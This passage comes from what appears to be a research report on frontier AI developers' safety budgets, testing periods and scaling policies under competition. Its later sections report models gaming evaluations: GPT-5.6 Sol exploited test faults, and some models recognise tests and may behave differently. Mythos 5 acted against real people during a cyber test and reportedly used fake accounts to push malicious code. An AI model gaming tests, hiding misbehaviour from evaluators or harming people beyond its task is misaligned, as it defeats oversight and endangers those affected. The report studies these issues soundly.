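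| xAI | Did not return the survey | No number |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |

(Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Red teams attack it to find its weaknesses.)

Z.ai's number covers people who build filters and prevent users from bypassing the model's rules, but not research on losing control of AI. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. A blank means only that a company did not give the Index a figure, and some companies may have given figures elsewhere.

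### Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive says the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gives no number (Amodei, 2026). These efforts include studying the risks, addressing them, informing the public and arguing for regulation, so the fraction could include lobbyists' salaries as well as alignment experiments. Amodei also promises to "redouble" safety work, which is hard to check because nobody outside the company knows the starting point.

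Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has revealed more about its finances. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with the responsible development of AI. This legally allows directors to spend on safety at the expense of profit, but it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount.

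In a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool", which it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. The same chips can therefore run a safety experiment one week and serve customers the next. Accounts that separate paying customers from everything else, like those behind Gan's 73 percent figure, group safety research with capability research.

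*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If even one percent of that went to safety, the sum would be $8 billion. The article also gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. Safety spending would have had to grow as fast to keep pace with revenue, and at that rate it would more than quadruple in a year.

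Mowshowitz thinks the company wants to look normal to investors, so the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, what Anthropic tells shareholders may understate its safety effort. In essays for the public and governments, the temptation is to overstate it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has published a more definite number for one kind of safety work. Its new monitoring of AI models uses about 20 percent extra computing power, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring's share of the total would be below 20 percent. If it covered everything OpenAI ran, every 100 units of work would need another 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take a sixth of the total, or about 17 percent. If it covered half of the work, its share would be about 9 percent.

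This monitoring is expensive because one powerful model has to review another's work. OpenAI described an earlier version of such a system, which monitors the company's internal coding agents, to the Future of Life Institute. A frontier-class model, set to its maximum reasoning effort, reviews each agent's full conversation, including its private reasoning and tool use. Spending on this monitoring rises with the use of agents, even if the company does no additional safety research.

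The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with the company, has made a much larger initial commitment of $25 billion to health and curing disease, and to technical solutions to "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within twelve months. Resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but it is impossible to work out a safety budget from the $25 billion without knowing how much will go to medicine. The money also belongs to the Foundation, so it doesn't show what OpenAI gives up when it builds a model.

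OpenAI's survey answer includes one small but clear figure, a $2 million grant programme for outside research on AI and mental health. More than 1,000 people or groups applied. The programme concerns harm to users of current models, which the company has commercial and legal reasons to prevent anyway.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three gave the Index a number to calculate a safety share from. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory also belong to companies with huge advertising businesses, so a company-wide research budget would not separate out AI spending, let alone AI safety spending.

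The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and recommended that the company build a substantial one. A company that ignores a survey could have safety staff the Institute doesn't know about. But a developer with a large safety team could easily improve its grade by disclosing the team, and xAI's grade fell from D to F in the latest edition.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

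The best-documented dispute over safety resources concerns a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got anything close to this.

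The pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, the company could keep its word and the promised chips would still fall from 20 percent of the total in 2023 to 1.25 percent in 2027.

OpenAI also never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources listed several readings:

- 20 percent in each of the four years;
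- 5 percent in each of the four years;
- 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years, and the bulk in the fourth.

Under the first reading, the team would get four times as much as under the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have supplied almost nothing in the first year and still been on schedule, so a small early allocation doesn't by itself prove that it broke its promise.

The refused requests for extra computing power are more damaging. OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could request extra "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

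OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and most of this rests on anonymous sources, who feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Departing employees had signed agreements that let OpenAI take back vested shares if they criticized it. (Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it.) But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, made the central complaint under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

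The timing gives little support to the claim that nearing a threshold causes cuts. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Altman. The team then lost the one leader with enough influence to get it chips. If the five are right, losing that leader explains the change better than any advance in OpenAI's models. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start, in which case progress during the team's ten months can't have caused it.

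Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work must keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". This stated policy is the opposite of the third link. They also wanted to put more weight on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future models safe. Superalignment's purpose had been closer to the theoretical work.

OpenAI's four-year computing pledge runs until July 2027, and it could be counted as met many times over if all safety work were included. If OpenAI now had eight times as much computing power as in July 2023, using a sixth of it for monitoring would exceed six times the promised amount. However, monitoring today's models differs from learning to control superhuman ones.

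### Closing, merging and adding teams

Two days after Sutskever left, Leike resigned and OpenAI told the remaining members of Superalignment, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported OpenAI's explanation that safety researchers should work among other researchers instead of being "cloistered". This reasoning has some merit, since a separate team can produce findings that the people training models never use. But Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

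Tan cites the 2024 resignations from OpenAI as evidence that developers trade safety for speed. The resignations are good evidence that experienced staff believed OpenAI was doing this, but they can't show how many hours or chips the company moved away from safety work. A researcher might resign over a lost dispute even if the total safety effort stayed the same.

A second closure came up in court in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission went to trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve its AGI Readiness team, which worked on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The report gives the same date for the end of Superalignment, but OpenAI had disbanded that team in May 2024. OpenAI let members of the teams look for other jobs in the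 company. Campbell left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do.

Her account gives an insider's view of whether the reorganisation preserved safety work. Moving people to new departments preserves that work only if the new departments want it done. But hers is one person's experience, and several other witnesses disputed the charge that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments, according to Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*. Each side called witnesses to win a case, and neither produced a count of safety staff before and after the reorganisation, which would be the most useful evidence here.

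The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed and doesn't establish whether total safety staffing rose or fell, because a team can shrink without changing its name and its staff can grow after the name is dropped. Anthropic introduced a safeguards research team in 2025. OpenAI's list for the Index includes groups working on automated alignment research, on overseeing and controlling AI systems, and on preventing models from scheming, which overlap with what Superalignment worked on. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to the OpenAI Foundation to lead its work on AI resilience, so some safety leadership has shifted from the company to the nonprofit. Meta lists preparedness, red teaming and alignment as a single team inside its superintelligence laboratory.

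### How a budget can double while its share halves

A hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for safety research. A year later, its total has grown to 400,000, at the rate in Gan's model, and it uses 10,000 for safety research. Safety research has twice as many chips as before, but its share has fallen from 5 to 2.5 percent.

If both numbers kept growing at those rates, safety work would have 40,000 of 6.4 million chips after three years, or about 0.6 percent, even though the company could truthfully announce at every point that it had doubled its safety computing.

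Whether a smaller share of computing power for safety research is a problem depends on what the researchers use it for. Suppose a developer trains its next model with four times as much computing power and doubles the amount for safety research. If studying a model takes one percent of the computing power needed to train it, each study of the new model takes four times as much as before. The researchers can then run only half as many studies, and the new model is probably harder to understand. If they can learn what they need from small models instead, they can run twice as many experiments as before, and the smaller share does no harm.

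### What to count

The share of staff that a company reports as working on safety can vary widely depending on which jobs it counts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff. Thirty study how people might lose control of AI, 70 build filters, monitor use and look for misuse, and 150 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Its safety share is 3 percent if it counts only the first group, 10 percent if it counts the first two and 25 percent if it counts all three.

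The last group is the hardest to classify. Its researchers often work mainly by having people compare a model's answers and training the model toward the ones they prefer. The Future of Life Institute's survey lists this work as product safety, but it also makes the product easier to sell. Safety research can also advance capabilities, as Gan notes. If an interpretability researcher discovers why a model gives up on long tasks, colleagues can use the discovery to build a better agent.

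This ambiguity matters for any rule that sets a minimum. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If staff numbers were used in place of budgets, the imaginary developer would reach three quarters of that target on the broadest count and less than a tenth of it on the narrowest. An outsider could probably tell from computing records whether chips were training a model or serving one, but would need much closer knowledge of the research to tell whether a training run was for safety.

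Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of safety research as AI agents take over more of the work. They exclude, for example, the Claude agents that outperformed two human researchers in Anthropic's supervision experiment. A company could do more safety research with fewer people, or keep all its safety researchers but give them too few chips to run agents.

### Can these figures link spending to nearness?

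Data on company budgets, computing power and staffing can't yet show whether capability gains near a critical threshold push AI developers to cut safety spending. The figures for OpenAI are a promised amount of computing power in 2023, the size of one team in 2024 and a monitoring overhead in 2026. Each measures something different, so together they can't form a trend.

The Index comes closer to a regular series, as the Institute is now on its fourth edition and keeps most of its indicators the same. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C and Meta rose from D to D+. The companies with the strongest models have the best grades, which would be surprising if being near the threshold were enough to make a developer neglect safety. But the grades don't measure spending. They depend on disclosure and written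 policies as well as practice, and rich companies can afford to do more of all three.

Even perfect yearly figures would be difficult to interpret, because capabilities, revenue and computing power have all been rising together. If the share of a company's spending that went to safety fell for three years, the fall would coincide with growth in both capabilities and sales. Researchers would need periods when capabilities and sales moved differently to separate their effects.

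OpenAI's revenue grew rapidly for years before February 2026, when its pretraining loss began to fall much faster. That timing may help separate the effect of commercial growth from the effect of nearness to the threshold. If commercial growth reduces the share of computing power that goes to safety, that share should have fallen during those years. If nearness reduces it, most of the fall should have come after February, assuming that loss tracks distance to the threshold at all. If OpenAI still divides its computing power every quarter, it has made more than a dozen allocations since the 2023 pledge, enough for a rough test. Evaluators working inside the company could run this test without publishing the underlying figures.

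Until someone does, several ordinary explanations fit the known facts at least as well as the third link. Commercial growth alone would shrink safety's share at a company like Anthropic, because it is hard to hire experienced safety researchers fast enough to match a 45 percent rise in revenue in one quarter. If growth were the cause, the share of other long-term research should shrink too. If safety's share shrank while research on new capabilities kept pace, growth would be a poor explanation.

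A shortage of computing power could explain why OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, and OpenAI's researchers were also competing for chips. Testing this explanation would require knowing how often managers turned down other teams. Scarcity alone would explain the refusals if all teams were turned down equally often, but if managers usually approved product teams' requests, the refusals would reflect OpenAI's priorities in dividing up scarce chips.

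A company could disband a safety team in a reorganisation without reducing its safety work. Tracking the 25 members of Superalignment for a year would show whether that happened there. Leike and Campbell suggest that, for some people, the work did not continue.

If a company moved safety work into product teams, spending on monitoring and testing would rise as research on future systems fell. Altman and Brockman described roughly this shift in 2024. The company's total safety budget could then be its largest ever even though it was doing less about the critical threshold.

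OpenAI's monitoring fits that pattern, and it is also a case of safety spending rising as a model came closer to a danger point. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, gave two reasons for stronger safeguards. They were a security incident that summer and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, one of the company's own capability thresholds. Because the two came within weeks of each other, nobody can say how much of the extra 20 percent OpenAI would have accepted because of the Astra evidence alone.

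## Has safety testing become shorter as models became more capable?

A developer whose rival is about to release a model can still put more money into safety testing, but each extra week of testing may delay its own launch by a week. Competition therefore affects testing time more directly than safety budgets. Testing time is also easier to track from public information, because companies announce their releases, some outside testers publish the dates when they got access, and leading developers usually describe their tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a major model.

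These traces suggest that testing time at OpenAI fell steeply between 2023 and early 2025. They show no clear further fall in 2026, although models became far more capable.

### From months to days

The evidence that testing time has fallen comes mainly from a Financial Times report of April 2025. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4 in 2023 but was now giving testers days, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this reckless and thought the company should be growing more cautious. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), from Investing.com, adds that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources.

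Eight sources make the fall in testing time hard to dismiss, but its size is less certain. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, and a small update to a model that testers already know should take less time to test. Some of GPT-4's six months of testing may also have been slack.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company promises to check for. The spokesperson's answer did not address how long staff have to do the checks. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

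In 2025, other companies released models before publishing the safety documents for them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. These delays do not prove that the tests were late or short. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But customers were using both models before outsiders could read the test results and object to them.

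### The releases of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for their main models of autumn 2026 at or very near release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, the day the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Cards published promptly can also be rushed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated April 7, and the company corrected it the next day. One correction updated the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the group's latest report.

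The length of outside testers' access gives a better idea of how much time was available for testing. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran a small number of its own tests and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Ten days was enough to assess Anthropic's evidence, but hardly enough to produce an independent set of measurements.

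The interval was longer for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) dates its observations to September 23, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later. METR had examined an early snapshot, so the developers may have changed the model before release. That time also may not all have gone to safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes prerelease testing in which the models moved large software projects to new systems and worked on the physics of black holes.

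SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the most exact timetable. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. It reported that an early variant with one layer of protection switched off rarely refused dangerous requests that earlier models had refused, although the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of the requests, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release.

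A few days of testing can find a real fault if the testers already have good tests and an earlier model for comparison. OpenAI also benefited from having 18 days left to act on the findings. If SecureBio had started four days before the launch, OpenAI would have had to choose between delaying it and launching with a known gap in one layer of its defences.

| Model | Release | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
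| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months |
| OpenAI's models of early 2025 | Various | Days, sometimes less than a week |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Ten business days of access for METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | METR's observations dated 47 days before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 22 days from SecureBio's first access to release |

The rows measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. The first two describe testing at OpenAI as a whole, and each of the others covers one outside group. A company's own staff can begin testing much earlier than an outside group.

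More frequent releases also explain part of the change. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. At that pace, a developer that tested every model for six months would have two or three models waiting at any time. If it instead tested five models a year for three weeks each, it would do 15 weeks of testing in total, compared with 26 weeks for a single model tested for six months. The yearly total would fall by less than half, although the time per model would fall by almost nine tenths. Much of what testers learn about one version also applies to the next, unless something important has changed.

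#### What outside testers may see and publish

Access includes what evaluators can examine and publish, as well as how many days they have. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, though METR approved the final text.

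*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

Outside testing can also shrink for reasons unrelated to a race. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In August 2026, it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. UK AISI announced on October 1, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most testing could resume. Anthropic released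 Mythos 5.1 during the pause, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated two days after that release. OpenAI's card does include UK AISI tests on other matters, such as whether people can monitor the model, and tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research.

### How much testing fits into a day

If automation makes testing much faster, a company can do as much testing in fewer days. A company that cuts testing from 26 weeks to one would have to do 26 times as much useful testing per day to match the earlier total, which is quite possible for tests that a computer can run and score.

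Companies have also moved some safety checks outside the period between the end of training and release. OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers monitoring during training and a review before a model goes into internal use. The time between the end of training and release therefore understates the total time spent on testing. Checks before internal use matter particularly for the critical threshold, because a model could escape its developer's control before release.

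Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates what automation can do. To search for security incidents, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes per transcript, one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 380 years to read the flagged ones.

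The same search shows that automated review, however fast, misses problems in files it never opens. Anthropic first used an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts and found roughly 141,000, but the agent missed a set that included an incident from January. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

Better safeguards also mean that testers need longer to find each weakness. The UK government reports that the time UK AISI's experts took to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. If the earlier figure was ten minutes, a tester who could have found about 240 such weaknesses in a 40-hour week would find only six at the later rate. A test that lasts a few days and finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than before that the safeguards have no weaknesses.

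Some tests no longer measure the strongest models well, however long they run. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 16 hours, a range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR is working on longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of a later METR article that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

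Models that cheat on tests create another difficulty. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. Its score depended heavily on how METR detected and counted those attempts. Running the same tests for another week would not have resolved this, because METR needed better tests and time to study the answers.

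### Models that suspect a test

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would in real use. More capable models are better at recognising tests, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity for signs that the model treated a situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent.

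UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a higher figure for a different measure. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without changing its behavior, so the results in those cases aren't necessarily worthless.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model breaks an important rule in 1 percent of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it mistook all of 1,000 tests for real situations, testers would expect to see ten violations. If it suspected 96 percent of the 1,000 tests, they would expect 0.4. They would need 25,000 tests to expect ten, and the measured rate would still be 0.04 percent, one twenty-fifth of the true rate. Automation can supply the extra tests, but testers cannot correct the rate unless they know how much suspicion changes the model's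 behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common the suspicion is but gives little idea of how much it changes behaviour or in which direction.

A model might also behave worse if it thinks its situation isn't real, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident that led to UK AISI's pause. In replications of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was acting against were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

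Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they could tell they were being tested. An extra week of testing before a launch probably wouldn't settle this, since two organisations with unusually good access can't.

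Testers can check whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models in this and other ways are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected in May. Developers can respond by making tests more realistic. For instance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the company's real internal coding work. Realistic tests take more effort to build, so models' awareness of being tested makes safety testing more expensive even if it takes the same number of days.

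### A model of falling investment in tests

A developer can spend less on testing long before a release by not building the tests. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the consequences.

They place AI systems on a single scale of danger and give every level a detection rate, r, which is higher where tests are better. A test for a level above the system's true ability always comes back negative. The estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. If r is constant, the chance that every test misses a system that has passed a danger threshold by d points is e^(−rd). One point past the threshold, that chance is 14 percent if r = 2 and 61 percent if r = 0.5.

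In their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and systems become one point more dangerous in each period. The table compares good tests with weaker ones, and shows what happens if the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built tests for greater dangers. (The percentages, and the detection rates of 2 and 0.5, follow from the paper's formula and its rounded results.)

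| Detection rate | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay if someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Below 0.01% | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 periods |

The last row has a shorter delay than the second because the average leaves out cases where nobody ever notices. Setting the threshold higher, beyond the range that good tests cover, raises the chance of missing it to more than 80 percent.

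Bova and colleagues then add market pressure, so developers invest less in new tests as systems become more capable and the rewards grow. At first, estimates of danger even become more accurate, because earlier spending paid for good tests for the next few levels of danger. Then the systems pass the levels those tests cover. In the simulation, the error jumps just after the threshold, and developers are very unlikely to notice that it has been crossed. A developer's past success at measuring danger could therefore be misleading when accuracy matters most.

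Delaying work on tests also causes problems, because the developer then has to pay for more of them in less time and knows less about how quickly the danger is rising. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. Spending everything on the first kind leaves a developer behind if progress speeds up, while spending everything on the second may leave it without warning until the threshold is very close.

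The model assumes the fall in investment, based on earlier work on technology races, including *Racing to the Precipice*. The simulation therefore shows what would follow from a fall but can't confirm that one is happening. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that all dangers can be ranked on one scale. Bova and colleagues tried to relate the model to real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, but concluded that detection rates are hard to infer from them.

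### How well the prediction fits

The troubles with METR's time-horizon tests look like the late stage of this model, because the tests worked well for years before AI models outgrew them. But METR is a nonprofit that sells no models, so a developer's wish to launch first doesn't directly explain why this happened. Tasks that take people several days are slow to build, and AI models improved quickly. Bova and colleagues list fast progress as a separate obstacle, because it leaves less time to build tests even if budgets aren't cut.

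There is also clear evidence of new investment in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company built after a security incident in the summer of 2026 to find out whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its permitted targets. SecureBio used an updated version of its main virology test that leaves less room for shortcuts. These examples don't fit a steady fall in spending on new tests, but spending could still be growing more slowly than it should.

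Release schedules fit another part of the prediction poorly. Bova and colleagues worry that competition could make progress come in a few large jumps, giving testers few chances to see how danger rises with ability. In late 2026 the leading companies were releasing new versions about every ten weeks, so testers had many chances but less time to test each version.

Better detection helps only if somebody acts on the results, even when the tests come in time. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that scores on Anthropic's biology tests keep rising and nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed its threshold. Bova and colleagues describe how people with a tight deadline may dismiss a warning as a false alarm and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

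### Rivals or the threshold?

The timing suggests that OpenAI shortened its testing more because of competition than because its models were nearer the critical threshold. While the company was testing GPT-4 in 2022, no competitor was selling a comparable chatbot. By April 2025 several were, and press accounts of the shorter tests named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. That explanation comes from journalists rather than from an internal document.

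In 2026, outside testers had two to three weeks with Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is no shorter than the periods of days that the Financial Times reported for much weaker models. If nearness to a critical threshold were the main cause of shorter testing, the 2026 periods should have been the shortest. Nothing in the public record shows a decline in testing time, though differences in how it was measured could hide one, especially in testing by the companies' own staff.

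Anthropic and OpenAI also had close release dates in 2026. Their September system cards came two days apart, and their November releases eight days apart. This would fit with each company watching the other's schedule, but two pairs of close dates could easily be chance, and they don't show that either company dropped a test. Anthropic did not always hurry. It released Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks after METR's observations, when GPT-6 Astra was already on the market.

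The value of the models may still affect how long testing lasts, because delaying a more valuable model loses more sales. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would increase that by 10 percent, each extra week of testing before release costs about $130 million in sales. For a company with a hundredth of the revenue, the same delay would cost about $1.3 million. Growing revenue therefore gives a developer a stronger reason to shorten its tests, even if no rival is about to release a model and the critical threshold is far off. But higher revenue also makes it easier to pay for tests that run alongside training, which need not delay the launch.

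## What happened to companies' own limits when rivals drew level?

Developers also face delay when a model reaches one of their capability thresholds. Several have published safety frameworks, which link these thresholds to the safeguards they will apply. As competition grew, Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks so that some of their duties depend on how rivals behave. Both have also adopted costly safeguards when a model came near one of their thresholds.

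### What it costs to cross a threshold

A safety framework needs a threshold, a way to test whether a model has reached it, and a list of the safeguards the developer must then apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level for each. ("Critical" is OpenAI's label, not this report's critical threshold.) A model is High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

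OpenAI's staff run automated tests on each major model and report the results to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. If the group finds that a model has reached the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. The group only advises the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

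Suppose the safeguards for a new level take 13 weeks to build. If each week of delay costs $130 million, as in the earlier example based on Anthropic's revenue, waiting would cost about $1.7 billion. If the company could avoid the delay by spending $300 million on safeguards in advance, it should do so whenever the chance of crossing the threshold is above about 18 percent.

A company could also avoid the $1.7 billion by moving the threshold, deciding that the test is unreliable or weakening the required safeguards. The main drawback of such a change is lost trust, and the savings grow as a model gets closer to the threshold. A promise to pause is easy to make while no model is near the point where it would apply.

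Uncertainty about a test result leads to more safeguards if a company must show that its model is below the threshold, and to fewer if someone must show that the model is above it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023 and quoted in PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

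The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its plans include keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

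Anthropic gave up the commitment because of what rivals might do, before any of them had forced it to. It argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

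Anthropic's public statements fit this explanation. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic describes its old promise as one that held regardless of what other developers did. But a footnote in the older policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

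The 2026 policy still requires Anthropic to delay in some situations. Most involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
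| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Competitors are level, and at least one has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

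The last row is inferred from what the others leave out; the policy does not state it. It describes a close race, where economic models predict the most danger. The commitments in the first two rows also depend on clear or strong evidence about rivals, which a developer will seldom have while companies keep their newest models secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Without such evidence, the policy does not require it to delay.

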